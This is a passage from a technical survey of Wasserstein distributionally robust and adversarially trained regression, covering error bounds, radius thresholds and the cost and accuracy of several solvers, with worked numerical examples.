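Moving a point raises its squared residual more if the residual is already large. At p = 2, the adversary can move the first point less in order to move the other two further. The extra movement this allows shrinks as p rises and is zero at p = ∞, so the worst-case loss is lowest there.

Expanding the squares gives a good approximation for every p. Let q = p/(p − 1), and let A_q(r) be the q-th root of the average of |rᵢ|^q. This is the root mean square of the residuals at p = 2 and their mean absolute value at p = ∞. The worst-case loss is at most

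M + 2ε‖β‖∗A_q(r) + ε²‖β‖∗²,

with equality at p = 2 and p = ∞. In between, the bound is very close when ε is small. For p = 3 in the example, both the bound and the exact value round to 3.350.

### Adversarially trained regression

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) gave the first results, which were for p = ∞. It compared adversarial training with older forms of regularisation, and plotted the coefficients against the radius for a data set of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables. With the ℓ∞ norm, the curves were almost indistinguishable from those of the lasso, including the coefficients that were exactly zero. With the Euclidean norm, the curves resembled those of ridge regression, except that a large enough radius made every coefficient zero.

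Part of this similarity is exact. Suppose all responses are positive, each feature has mean zero, and the coefficients are small enough that no prediction exceeds its response. Every residual y − β·x is then positive or zero, and the average residual is just the average response ȳ, whatever β is. The worst-case loss becomes

M + 2εȳ‖β‖∗ + ε²‖β‖∗²,

which is the mean squared error plus an increasing function of ‖β‖∗. With the ℓ∞ norm, its minimiser is therefore also a lasso fit for some penalty coefficient. The formula also has an awkward consequence for a model without an intercept. Adding 100 to every response raises ȳ, and so strengthens the penalty, although the relationship between the features and the response has not changed.

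In the 2008 derivation of the square-root lasso, an adversary perturbs the table of training features directly, with a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation to each column (one feature across all the data points). Limiting the size of the perturbation to each row (one data point) instead gives adversarial training.

### Prediction error without knowing the noise level

Suppose the responses follow yᵢ = β°·xᵢ + eᵢ, with true coefficients β° and noise eᵢ. The in-sample error is the average squared difference between the fitted and true predictions at the training points, (1/N) Σᵢ ((β̂ − β°)·xᵢ)². Stefansson and colleagues bound it for every p from 2 to ∞, provided that

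ε > 2 ‖(1/N) Σᵢ eᵢxᵢ‖ / A_q(e).

The in-sample error is then at most

6ε‖β°‖∗A_q(e) + 2ε²‖β°‖∗².

With the ℓ∞ norm, the numerator in the condition on ε measures the strongest chance correlation between the noise and any single feature. A radius that meets the condition is enough to keep the model from fitting these chance correlations. If the noise is normal and the features are bounded, the required radius shrinks in proportion to √(log d / N), and the error bound shrinks as N^(−1/2).

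Doubling the noise doubles both the numerator and the denominator, so the required radius does not change. The square-root lasso has this pivotal property at p = 2. Ribeiro and colleagues proved it for p = ∞ in 2023, and Stefansson and colleagues extend it to every p between 2 and ∞. The modeller still needs to know the scale of the features, and the error still grows with the noise.

For ten features between −1 and 1 and the ℓ∞ norm, the formula behind the theorem gives a radius of about 0.34 with 1,000 training points and 0.10 with 10,000. Each radius satisfies the condition with a probability of at least 97%.

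A faster rate of 1/N is possible under stronger assumptions. Only s of the true coefficients can be nonzero, the ℓ∞ norm must measure feature distance, and the features must satisfy a restricted eigenvalue condition. This condition concerns changes v to the coefficients that are concentrated on a few features: for some set of at most s features, the absolute changes outside the set add up to at most three times those inside it. Every such change must alter the predictions noticeably, so that

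(1/N) Σᵢ (v·xᵢ)² ≥ κ²‖v‖₂²

for some fixed κ > 0. The condition fails if two features are nearly identical, because raising one coefficient and lowering the other then hardly affects the predictions.

Under these assumptions, the bound is proportional to ε² instead of ε, which gives s² log d / N for the radius above. Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, had already obtained s log d / N for p = ∞ when there are more features than data points. No method can improve on that rate by more than a logarithmic factor for all coefficient vectors with s nonzero entries. The extra factor of s in the newer bound comes at least partly from a loose step in the proof, which bounds the sum of s absolute values by s times their Euclidean norm when √s times is enough. Using √s would turn s² into s, although another part of the bound contains ‖β°‖₁, which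 also tends to grow with s.

### What the simulations test

Stefansson and colleagues checked both rates with p = 2, 3, 6 and ∞. For the fast rate, they used ten independent features between −1 and 1, five true coefficients equal to 3 and five equal to 0, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The error fell in proportion to 1/N for all four values of p.

This confirms the rate but does not show that robustness helps, because the expected in-sample error of ordinary least squares in this setting is 0.25 × 10/N, which also falls as 1/N. At N = 10,000, that error is 0.00025. A square-root lasso with a radius of 0.1, about what the theorem requires, shrinks each nonzero coefficient by roughly 0.16 and has an error of about 0.04. The required radius is far too large when there are plenty of data and few features.

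The experiment for the slow rate used two features with correlation 1 − 3/√N, which rose from about 0.95 at N = 4,096 to 0.97 at N = 10,240. The error fell in proportion to N^(−1/2), as predicted. But this rate requires the features to become more alike as the sample grows. If the correlation stayed at 0.95, the restricted eigenvalue condition would hold with a small κ, and the error would eventually fall as 1/N.

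### Very large and very small radii

If the radius is large enough, the best model ignores the features. Stefansson and colleagues prove that β = 0 is optimal exactly when

ε ≥ ‖(1/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ‖ / A_q(y).

For the two training points in the previous section, with x = 1 and responses 0 and 2, the numerator is 1. The threshold is 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 at p = 2, about 0.79 at p = 3 and 1 at p = ∞. Increasing p never lowers the threshold, because it never increases A_q(y).

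Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) use this threshold to choose a default radius in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*. They repeatedly replace the responses with freshly simulated normal noise, compute the threshold for p = ∞ each time, and take the 95th percentile. If the real responses were normal noise, this radius would set every coefficient to zero about 95% of the time. The calculation uses the real features but needs no estimate of the noise level and no cross-validation.

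At the other extreme, a small radius may not prevent overfitting. Suppose there are more features than data points and the points' feature vectors are linearly independent. Many coefficient vectors then fit the training data perfectly, and the one with the smallest dual norm is the minimum-norm interpolator. The robust fit equals this interpolator for every radius up to a positive threshold, whereas ridge regression only approaches it as the penalty goes to zero.

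The reason is a trade-off between residuals and coefficients. Let αᵢ be the rate at which the smallest possible ‖β‖∗ changes as yᵢ changes. At p = ∞, leaving a small residual h at point i adds 2ε‖β‖∗h/N to the worst-case loss, but the smaller coefficients save up to 2ε²‖β‖∗|αᵢ|h. A perfect fit is therefore best as long as Nε|αᵢ| ≤ 1 for every point, which gives the threshold

1 / (N max |αᵢ|).

The threshold is the same for every p above 2, because the adversary spreads its budget equally when all the residuals are zero. At p = 2, it is 1/(√N‖α‖₂), which is at least as high. (If several vectors α are possible, the one that gives the highest threshold counts.)

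For example, suppose we have two points with three features, x₁ = (1, 0, 0) and x₂ = (0, 1, 0), with responses 3 and 4, and use Euclidean distance. The interpolator is (3, 4, 0), with length 5, and α = (0.6, 0.8). The model fits perfectly up to a radius of 1/(2 × 0.8) = 0.625 for p > 2 and up to 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 for p = 2. At p = 2, β = 0 is optimal above that same radius, so the solution jumps from the interpolator to zero. At p = ∞, β = 0 is optimal only above about 0.714, so for radii between 0.625 and 0.714 the solution is neither the interpolator nor zero.

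Real data usually leave more room, but the transition into interpolation is still abrupt. Ribeiro and colleagues observed it at the predicted radius in all five settings of their 2023 experiments, and Stefansson and colleagues observed it for other orders with 30 points and 60 features. Interpolation is not always bad. In the 2023 experiments on predicting a wheat trait, tuned adversarial training clearly beat the interpolator with 1,000 genetic features, but the gap mostly disappeared as the number of features grew.

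### Two solvers

The worst-case loss has a simple formula only for p = 2 and p = ∞. For other orders, a training algorithm also has to find the budgets tᵢ, and Stefansson and colleagues offer two methods for finding them.

Their saddle-point solver removes the squares with the identity a² = max over α ≥ 0 of (αa − α²/4). For fixed multipliers αᵢ, the expression is linear in the budgets, so the best budgets have a closed form. Substituting them leaves

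min over β, max over α ≥ 0 of [ N^(1/p) ε‖β‖∗‖α‖_q + Σᵢ (αᵢ|rᵢ| − αᵢ²/4) ],

where ‖α‖_q is the q-th root of the sum of the αᵢ^q. After a change of variables from αᵢ to αᵢ^q, this is convex in β and concave in the new variables, and general software for such problems can solve it.

The second solver repeats ridge regression with changing weights. It relies on another identity: the square of a sum of positive numbers, (a + b)², is the smallest value of a²/η + b²/(1 − η) for η between 0 and 1. For a = 3 and b = 1, equal weights give 18 + 2 = 20, and the best weight, η = 3/4, gives 12 + 4 = 16. With the ℓ∞ norm, the same trick turns (|rᵢ| + tᵢ‖β‖₁)² into a weighted sum of squared residuals and squared coefficients. Each round has three steps:

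1. Find the worst budgets tᵢ for the current β. For 2 < p < ∞, this takes a search over λ and a one-dimensional search for each point.
2. Give point i the weight 1 + tᵢ‖β‖₁/|rᵢ|, and give each squared coefficient a penalty proportional to 1/|βⱼ|.
3. Solve the weighted ridge regression to get a new β.

Small coefficients get large penalties, which drives many of them towards zero. A tiny constant added inside the absolute values prevents division by zero.

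The two solvers' worst-case losses differed by only 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ in the fast-rate experiment. The ridge solver was several orders of magnitude faster for p = 2 and p = ∞, but only slightly faster for p = 3 and p = 6, where both took much longer. Stefansson and colleagues do not know whether the saddle-point formulation or its software causes the difference in speed.

The ridge solver extends the one that Ribeiro and colleagues designed for p = ∞ in their 2024 paper. In their largest example, they predicted a trait of 504 wheat lines from whole-genome data. Their solver finished in under five minutes, whereas the general-purpose package CVXPY had not converged after a day. With the default radius, the model explained 35% of the variance in new data (interquartile range 27% to 46%), about as well as a lasso tuned by cross-validation, which explained 38% (27% to 41%).

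On seven other regression data sets, they attacked the test features by up to 0.2 each. Adversarial training then beat the lasso every time. The smallest gap was on diamond prices, with an R² of 0.64 against 0.61, and the largest was on the ages of abalone, with 0.18 against −0.37. (A negative R² is worse than always predicting the mean.)

*Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) extends the p = ∞ method to kernel regression, which fits curved functions. The adversary perturbs the kernel's internal representation of each point instead of the original features, so the worst case still has a closed form. Repeated kernel ridge regression solves the problem, and the radius again does not depend on the noise level.

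### Whether the order matters

Stefansson and colleagues' error bounds have the same rate for every p, and their simulated errors were also similar. But the bounds are only upper bounds, so two values of p with the same bound could still have very different errors. Stefansson and colleagues leave open whether any do.

The approximation with A_q(r) suggests that the order p matters little when the residuals are roughly normal. Their mean absolute value is then about 80% of their root mean square, so raising the radius by 25% at p = ∞ gives about the same penalty as at p = 2. Choosing the radius by cross-validation would make this adjustment automatically.

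Outliers could make more of a difference. If 99 residuals have size 1 and one has size 100, the root mean square is about 10 and the mean absolute value is about 2, so the same radius penalises the coefficients five times as heavily at p = 2. Tuning the radius can correct for this too, but not for a second difference, which shows in the weights of the ridge solver. At p = 2, all the points have equal weights because the budgets are proportional to the residuals, whereas at p = ∞ the weight is 1 + ε‖β‖∗/|rᵢ|, which is higher for points with small residuals. If ε‖β‖∗ is much larger than most residuals, the fit behaves more like an absolute-loss fit, which is less sensitive to outliers. None of the simulations by Stefansson and colleagues included heavy-tailed noise, where this difference would be easiest to detect.

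Experiments with other losses do not settle the question for the squared loss. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression* (2026) varied both the order and the norm in simulations with the quantile loss and found that every robust version improved on the ordinary method, especially in small samples. Ranking the orders requires exact errors instead of upper bounds. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimation in High Dimensions*, Aolaritei, Shafiee and Dörfler (2022) calculate these errors for orders 1 and 2 in the limit where N and d grow in proportion. For p = ∞, Javanmard and colleagues published an asymptotic analysis of adversarially trained linear regression in 2020. Stefansson and colleagues leave the proportional limit to future work.

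## Algorithms and what they cost

Some of the robust problems described so far need no new algorithm. When the worst case equals the ordinary fitting objective plus a norm penalty, as for the square-root lasso or logistic regression with κ = ∞, existing software for regularised regression can solve the problem. Repeated ridge regression solves the squared-loss problem for the other orders p. Special algorithms are useful when labels can flip, features are bounded or the model is not linear. The faster ones usually give up exactness, generality or control over ε.

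### General-purpose solvers

An interior-point solver works directly on the finite convex program. It adds to the objective a barrier, which is a term that goes to infinity at the edge of the allowed region, and minimises the sum by Newton's method. It then weakens the barrier and repeats. A few dozen rounds usually give a very accurate solution, and the solver needs little tuning. But each round requires solving a system of linear equations that grows with the program. In robust logistic regression, every new training point adds one variable and two constraints.

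In 2019, Li and colleagues timed an interior-point algorithm on this program, using the MATLAB toolbox YALMIP on a desktop computer. With 100 features, it took 19 seconds for 1,000 training points, 288 seconds for 5,000 and 1,165 seconds for 10,000. Doubling the data from 5,000 points quadrupled the time, though some of this growth is probably due to the software. Each variable sᵢ appears in only two constraints, and a solver that exploits this needs about Nd² operations per iteration, which grows linearly with N.

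A solver can run out of memory before it runs out of time. *A Shrinkage Path Heuristic for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Meng, Cory-Wright and Wiesemann, 2026) studies a newsvendor problem with several products, where the loss is a maximum of 2ⁿ linear pieces for n products. With 20 products and only 15 training points, there are nearly 16 million combinations of point and piece, and the solver exhausted 64 GB of memory. The paper used an order-1 ball with Euclidean distance. The program would have stayed small with the ℓ1 distance, because that distance, like the loss, is a sum over products.

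### Adding the worst violations

A cutting-plane method avoids writing out the whole program by solving it with only some of the constraints, adding those the solution violates most, and repeating. The column-and-constraint method for categorical features is one example. The same approach also works for the dual's infinitely many constraints, sᵢ ≥ ℓ(z) − λ‖z − zᵢ‖ for every training point i and every possible point z.

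In the earlier example, with one training point at 0, the loss max(0, z − 1), order 1 and a limit of z ≤ 2, the method can start with only the constraint for z = 0, which is s ≥ 0. The minimum of λε + s is then zero, at λ = 0 and s = 0. At these values, the worst violation is at z = 2, where the loss is 1, so the method adds the constraint s ≥ 1 − 2λ. For ε < 2, the new minimum is ε/2, at λ = ½. No point now violates its constraint, so ε/2 is the exact worst case.

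As with categorical features, a modeller who stops early still has a lower and an upper bound. If the worst violation is 0.01, for example, the true worst-case loss is at most 0.01 higher than the computed value.

Luo and Mehrotra (2017), in *Decomposition Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Optimization using Wasserstein Metric*, prove that this kind of method stops after finitely many rounds if the set of possible points is closed and bounded and the loss is continuous. If the constraint at one point holds, the constraints at nearby points can't be badly violated. Each new point must therefore lie at least some minimum distance from all the earlier ones, and only finitely many such points fit in a bounded region. The resulting bound on the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of features, so we can infer little from it about the method's speed.

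For losses that are convex in β, a version of the method picks a solution strictly inside the current constraints, not on their boundary. In the rounds between one added constraint and the next, the solution's distance from the optimal value shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. This rate does not bound the number of constraints the method has to add.

Heart rates and blood pressures are never negative or arbitrarily high, but the finite program for logistic regression lets the adversary move them anywhere. Luo and Mehrotra allow for such limits by accepting any closed, bounded support, including one with whole-number features. However, each round requires solving N maximisation problems, which can be NP-hard. For linear predictors, they suggest a branch-and-bound search, which divides the range of β·x into sections and discards those that cannot contain the maximum.

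In tests on 11 UCI data sets with 50 to 150 training points, robust logistic regression typically took 20 to 50 rounds of searching to reach five-digit accuracy. The final program had three to ten constraints per training point, and the total time was up to about 100 times that of ordinary logistic regression. The robust model had a significantly higher ROC-AUC in 24 of 44 comparisons and a significantly lower one in seven.

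These gains are over ordinary logistic regression, so a standard penalty might have achieved many of them. The choice of support is also strange, because the theory assumes that the support contains every training point. For each class, it included only points with every feature within one standard deviation of its mean. With ten independent, normally distributed features, only about 2% of training points would meet that condition.

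### Splitting the logistic regression problem

Li and colleagues designed a much faster algorithm for one specific problem, robust logistic regression with a finite label cost. For a fixed λ, training means minimising

(1/N) Σᵢ [ log(1 + exp(−mᵢ)) + max(0, mᵢ − λκ) ] subject to ‖β‖∗ ≤ λ,

where mᵢ = yᵢ β·xᵢ is the margin. Adding λε gives the full objective. The algorithm has an outer search over λ and an inner method that finds the best β for each λ it tries.

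The outer search needs an upper limit on λ. Li and colleagues derive one from the program's optimality conditions, but a scaling argument is shorter. Suppose β and λ are optimal, and multiply both by a factor s. The norm constraint still holds, and the objective becomes

sλε + (1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−s mᵢ)) + (s/N) Σᵢ max(0, mᵢ − λκ).

This must be lowest at s = 1, so its derivative there is zero:

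λε = (1/N) Σᵢ mᵢ/(1 + exp(mᵢ)) − (1/N) Σᵢ max(0, mᵢ − λκ).

The function m/(1 + eᵐ) peaks at just under 0.2785, near m = 1.28, and the last term can only lower the right-hand side, so λ ≤ 0.2785/ε. For the three-point example with ε = 0.1 and κ = 1, this bound is 2.785, while the best λ is about 0.22.

The lowest achievable objective is a convex function of λ, so the algorithm can use golden-section search. The search compares the objective at two values of λ inside the current interval and discards the end that cannot contain the minimum. Each new evaluation shrinks the interval to about 62% of its length, so 24 evaluations narrow it by a factor of 100,000.

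Finding β for a given λ is harder. The term max(0, mᵢ − λκ) has a kink, where ordinary gradient descent can stall, and every margin depends on all the coefficients. The remedy is to give each margin a stand-in variable uᵢ and require uᵢ = mᵢ. The kinks then involve only one variable each. The algorithm enforces the requirement gradually, using a multiplier wᵢ for each point and a penalty weight a on the squared mismatch. It repeats three updates:

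1. Choose the β with ‖β‖∗ ≤ λ whose margins are closest, in total squared distance, to the values uᵢ + wᵢ/a. This is a least-squares problem with d variables.
2. Update each uᵢ separately, replacing the log loss by its tangent at the old uᵢ. If the tangent has slope gᵢ, compute vᵢ = mᵢ − (wᵢ + gᵢ/N)/a. If vᵢ is at most λκ, set uᵢ = vᵢ. If it is more than 1/(Na) above λκ, set uᵢ = vᵢ − 1/(Na). Otherwise, set uᵢ = λκ.
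3. Subtract a(mᵢ − uᵢ) from each wᵢ, so that a mismatch that persists counts for more in the next round.

This algorithm is a variant of the alternating direction method of multipliers, a standard way to split a problem into easier parts. Li and colleagues prove that the error in the objective, evaluated at the average of the first K solutions, falls at least as fast as 1/K if the penalty weight is constant and large enough. In practice, the algorithm was faster when the weight grew by 5% per round, but the proof does not cover this version.

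The 2019 comparison used simulated data and subsets of the Adult data set, a collection of census records. The table gives times in seconds.

| Data | Points | Features | Interior-point | Splitting, constant weight | Splitting, growing weight | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 1,000 | 100 | 19.2 | 1.69 | 0.38 | 51 |
| Simulated | 5,000 | 100 | 287.7 | 7.08 | 0.64 | 451 |
| Simulated | 10,000 | 100 | 1,165.4 | 19.75 | 1.37 | 852 |
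| Adult, a1a | 1,605 | 123 | 25.6 | – | 2.93 | 9 |
| Adult, a6a | 11,220 | 123 | 413.7 | – | 4.68 | 88 |
| Adult, a9a | 32,561 | 123 | 2,993.3 | – | 7.08 | 423 |

The speed-up of more than 800 times was measured on the largest simulated problem, using the version of the algorithm without a convergence proof. With a constant weight, the algorithm solved the same problem about 59 times faster than the interior-point solver. The comparison dates from 2019 and used a single general-purpose solver. Newer solvers with built-in support for the exponential cone would probably narrow the gap. Still, solving a problem with 32,561 points in seven seconds is impressive whatever the baseline. Li and colleagues also report that their solutions were more accurate than the solver's in every experiment.

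They also compared the models on ten classification tasks, choosing ε and κ by cross-validation, and found the robust model 0.06 to 0.36 percentage points more accurate than regularised logistic regression. Even gains this small may be worthwhile when a robust fit takes a few seconds.

### Fixing the price of transport

None of these methods is practical for a neural network, whose loss is not convex in its parameters and has no finite convex program. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, make the problem manageable by choosing λ instead of ε. They minimise

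(1/N) Σᵢ sup over z of [ ℓ(β, z) − λ‖z − zᵢ‖² ],

where β now stands for all the network's parameters. Each step draws a training point and uses gradient ascent to find the moved point z that maximises the expression in brackets. It then changes β to lower the loss at z. In their experiments, the ascent took 15 steps and only the features could move.

The ascent is reliable if the inner objective is concave. This holds if λ ≥ M/2, as with the small radii discussed earlier, where M is an upper bound on the loss's second derivatives with respect to z. If λ is strictly above M/2, the best move is unique and gradient ascent approaches it at a geometric rate. For logistic regression, M is at most ‖β‖₂²/4, so any λ above ‖β‖₂²/8 is large enough.

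Many neural networks use rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. M does not exist for these networks because of the kink at zero, and Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst move for them is NP-hard. They instead use exponential linear units, which are smooth at zero. Even then, the inner objective was concave for only 98% of the training images in their main experiment.

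When the inner objective is concave everywhere, the method converges to a stationary point, where the gradient of the robust objective is zero. The average squared gradient falls as 1/√T after T steps, the same rate as in ordinary training of a non-convex model. Stopping the inner ascent early adds a small error that does not shrink with T.

The drawback of this approach is that the modeller no longer chooses ε. For the three points from the logistic regression section, with order 2, fixed labels and λ = 0.5, the best moves at β = 1 are about 0.13, 0.50 and 0.87, and their root mean square is 0.58. At β = 0.5, the same λ gives a root mean square of only 0.25. The radius therefore changes as the model trains, and the modeller learns its final value only afterwards.

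The fitted model has a guarantee for whatever radius it ends up with. For β = 1, the average loss at the moved points is 0.949, which is exactly the worst-case loss over the ball of radius 0.58. For any other radius ε, the dual gives an upper bound of λε² plus the average of the inner maxima. At ε = 0.3, this bound is 0.824, while the exact worst case is about 0.791.

A modeller who wants a particular ε could train repeatedly with different values of λ until the radius is right. This works only if the required λ keeps the inner objective concave, so the method is effectively limited to fairly small radii. Sinha and colleagues also extend the guarantee to the true distribution when the loss is bounded, with an extra error term that shrinks as 1/√N. They concede that this term may be too large for security-critical uses.

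The main test used a convolutional network to recognise MNIST digits. Training with the new method took five to ten times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training. All the methods reached at least 99% accuracy on clean test images. The new method matched or beat the others against small attacks but did worse against large ones, for which the theory no longer holds.

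For linear predictors, there is less reason to fix λ. Meng and colleagues report in their literature review that Blanchet, Murthy and Fan Zhang showed that each inner search becomes a line search when the transport cost is quadratic, and developed stochastic gradient methods with convergence guarantees for the outer problem.

### Smoothing the inner maximum

Another way to avoid a difficult maximisation is to replace it with an average that favours high values. For a temperature T > 0, the soft maximum of a function g is

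T log E[exp(g(z)/T)],

where z has some reference distribution. As T approaches zero, the soft maximum approaches the highest value of g on the support of the reference distribution. Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026), in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*, apply this to every inner maximisation, which gives the objective

λε² + (T/N) Σᵢ log E[ exp( (ℓ(z) − λ‖z − zᵢ‖²)/T ) ].

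Here z is normally distributed around the training point zᵢ with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. The objective is smooth, and it is jointly convex in β and λ if the loss is convex in β. The loss need not be concave or Lipschitz in z.

*Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2021) builds the smoothing into the distance. The Sinkhorn distance adds an entropy term to the transport cost, equal to a multiple of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the coupling and a reference coupling in which the destination does not depend on the starting point. The dual has almost the same form as the objective above, except that the temperature is λ times the entropy multiple and so changes during training.

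With an entropy term, the worst-case distribution spreads over the whole support of the reference distribution instead of being concentrated on at most N + 1 points. Cescon, Martin and Ferrari-Trecate (2026), in *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control*, consider this more realistic for continuous noise. They also prove that the Sinkhorn set lies inside the unsmoothed transport ball of the same radius and shrinks as the entropy multiple grows. If the reference distribution is continuous, no distribution in the set can put positive probability on a single point, so the set does not contain P̂.

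A smaller set means a lower worst-case loss. The soft maximum has the same bias, because an average of exponentials cannot exceed the largest one. Suppose the loss is z, the training point is 0, λ = ½ and σ = 1. The exact maximum of z − z²/2 is 0.5. The soft maximum is 0.472 at T = 0.01 and 0.335 at T = 0.1. At T = 1 it is −0.097, which is lower than the zero the adversary gets by not moving. A modeller who wants an upper bound on the true loss therefore cannot treat the smoothed value as the Wasserstein worst case.

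Estimating the soft maximum from samples adds more bias. The expectation rarely has a closed form, so the usual method draws S points near each training point and weights them in proportion to exp((ℓ(z) − λ‖z − zᵢ‖²)/T). The gradient estimate is the weighted average of the gradients at these points. With S = 1, the single point has a weight of 1 whatever its loss, so the method just trains on data with random noise added. Villuendas and colleagues prove that the bias disappears as S grows.

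A low temperature reduces the smoothing bias but makes sampling harder, because the highest sampled value gets nearly all the weight. The bound on the variance of the gradient contains the factor exp(4B/T), where B is the largest absolute loss. For B = 1 and T = 0.1, this factor exceeds 10¹⁷. The actual variance may be far smaller, but the bound is little help in choosing S. Sampling is also harder in high dimensions, because random moves rarely point in the most damaging direction.

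For squared Euclidean cost, the convergence proof by Villuendas and colleagues also requires the radius ε to be larger than σ√d, the root mean square distance between the random points and the training points. With 100 features and σ = 0.1, ε must exceed 1.

Wang and colleagues accept biased gradients and use stochastic mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent that can adapt its steps to the shape of the feasible set. They show that the number of samples needed for a given accuracy nearly matches that of ordinary fitting, for both smooth and non-smooth losses. However, Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, notes that the theory behind such methods often assumes a bounded loss, which rules out the log loss and the squared loss unless both the data and the coefficients are bounded. His algorithms sample from the worst-case distribution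 directly during training, which also gives the modeller damaging scenarios for stress tests.

### Constraints on the decision

Many decisions have to satisfy complicated constraints. For example, the flows in a road network must add up to the demand between every pair of places. After an ordinary gradient step, an algorithm has to find the nearest feasible decision, which can be expensive. Villuendas and colleagues avoid this by combining the soft maximum with the Frank-Wolfe method. At each step, their algorithm

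1. estimates the gradient from a small batch of training points and averages it with earlier estimates to reduce noise;
2. finds the feasible decision that minimises the linear function with this gradient;
3. moves part of the way from the current decision towards that one.

Minimising a linear function is often easy even when the constraints are complicated. In traffic routing, it means finding shortest paths, and in a regression with a limit on ‖β‖₁, it means picking the feature with the largest gradient entry in absolute value.

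The error bound falls only as t^(−1/3) after t steps, so halving it takes eight times as many steps. Memory can also be a problem. In one example, choosing connections in a network with 350 possible links involves a 350 × 350 table of uncertain costs. With 100 training tables and 10 samples around each, a full gradient requires about 122 million random numbers. Using batches of ten training tables reduces this to about 12 million.

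The traffic experiment used a standard model of Sioux Falls with 24 junctions and 76 links, and Villuendas and colleagues capped each run at 5,000 steps. On test data that differed from the training data, the average cost was 1.04 million for the robust solution and 1.92 million for the ordinary one. The temperature was 0.001, while the costs were in the hundreds of thousands. Unless the software rescaled the costs, almost all the weight must have gone to the worst of the 100 sampled points, which made the method closer to a random search for the maximum than to a smooth average.

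### Two shortcuts

Each of these algorithms solves the problem for one set of tuning parameters, but modellers usually try many radii. Meng and colleagues avoid most of this work with a heuristic that needs just two solutions. One is the ordinary fit (ε = 0), and the other minimises the loss at the worst possible point (very large ε). They search only weighted averages of the two and choose the weight by cross-validation.

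With five-fold cross-validation and 31 candidate radii, the exact method solves 155 robust problems. The heuristic needs one worst-point solution and six ordinary fits, including a final one on all the data. In the newsvendor experiments, the heuristic was about 1,000 times faster than exact Wasserstein DRO or Sinkhorn DRO. On shifted test data, it achieved 85% to 110% of Wasserstein DRO's median improvement over ordinary fitting. For scheduling up to 20 appointments, it was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster and achieved 45% to 70% of the improvement.

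Most of the time saved comes from tuning, and Meng and colleagues say that the gain for a single radius is typically modest. The newsvendor problem is also a favourable case because both of its solutions have simple formulas. Applying the same idea to the dual gives a lower bound on the exact optimum, which can be used to bound the heuristic's error.

The heuristic would be of little use for logistic regression with features whose values are unbounded. Every nonzero β has unbounded worst-case loss, so the second solution is β = 0, and averaging it with the ordinary coefficients only scales them all down by the same factor. This makes the predicted probabilities less extreme, but it never changes which label the model predicts and cannot remove individual features.

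Fonseca and Junca (2025), in *Scenario-based Regularization*, simplify the objective instead. They start from the small-radius approximation for order 2, which penalises the root mean square of the gradient norms, but calculate the penalty only at a few chosen scenarios, such as representative training points or past crises. In linear regression with a fixed response and the absolute loss, every gradient has norm ‖β‖∗ wherever the residual is not zero, so the penalty is ε‖β‖∗ whichever scenarios the modeller picks. For the squared loss, the penalty depends on the scenarios because it is 2ε‖β‖∗ times the root mean square of their residuals.

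One test of the method used a newsvendor problem with five products, 50 training points and either 5 or 15 scenarios. Because the gradient jumps where demand equals the order quantity, the penalty needs a binary variable for each product and scenario, which makes the program non-convex. In most of 200 repetitions, the method lowered both the expected cost and the tail risk compared with ordinary fitting. But each repetition used the radius that gave the lowest expected cost on the test distribution, and that choice largely accounts for the improvement in expected cost.

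The order-2 problem is easy here, although Fonseca and Junca justify the shortcut by arguing that it is intractable because two-stage linear programs of this kind are NP-hard in general. The newsvendor's cost and the squared Euclidean distance are both sums over products, so each inner search splits into five one-dimensional searches with two linear pieces each.

### Software and a comparison

Most of the exact methods can run on general-purpose software. In Python, a modeller can write the convex program in CVXPY, which translates it into a standard form for a solver such as MOSEK or Gurobi. Meng and colleagues used CVXPY 1.7.3 with MOSEK 11.0.29 and Gurobi 12.0.3 on a single processor thread. Li and colleagues have published code for their splitting method. Among the dedicated libraries, RSOME is for writing robust optimisation problems, and skwdro provides entropy-smoothed Wasserstein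 models that work with the machine-learning libraries scikit-learn and PyTorch.

The problem sizes in the table come from different computers and different years, so they show what size of problem each method has handled, not which method is faster.

| Method | Losses covered | Exact or approximate | Cost per step | Largest problem described above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior-point | Any loss with a finite convex program | Exact | One linear system, which grows with N and the number of pieces | Logistic regression with 32,561 points and 123 features, in 50 minutes |
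| Cutting planes | Any continuous loss whose inner search is solvable | Exact up to a chosen tolerance | N searches and one growing program | Logistic regression with 150 points |
| Splitting | Log loss with a finite label cost | Exact in the limit | One least-squares problem and N short updates | Logistic regression with 32,561 points and 123 features, in 7 seconds |
| Fixed λ | Smooth losses, including neural networks | No control over ε; the inner maximum is accurate if λ is large enough | About 15 gradient steps for each point drawn | Convolutional network for MNIST digits |
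| Entropy smoothing | Almost any loss | Approximate, with a worst case that is too low | S samples for each point in the batch | Network with 350 possible links and 122,500 uncertain costs |
| Shrinkage path | Losses convex in the decision, with a finite worst point | Approximate, with a computable error bound | One evaluation for each weight, after the two solutions | 20 products with 15 training points |
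| Scenario penalty | Losses with known gradients | Approximate | One program, which may need yes-or-no variables | 5 products with 50 training points |

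## Choosing the radius and the transport cost

The algorithms in the previous section take the transport cost as given, and most also take the radius ε as given. A modeller can choose ε using a bound on the distance between the training data and the true distribution, the less demanding profile method, or cross-validation.

### Making the ball contain the true distribution

Concentration inequalities give a radius for which the ball contains the true distribution P, and the worst-case loss is therefore an upper bound on the true loss, with a chosen probability such as 95%. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues used one for logistic regression in 2015. It requires light tails, meaning that E[exp(‖2x‖ᵃ)] is finite for some a > 1. For large N, the radius is

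ε = ( log(c₁/η) / (c₂N) )^(1/d),

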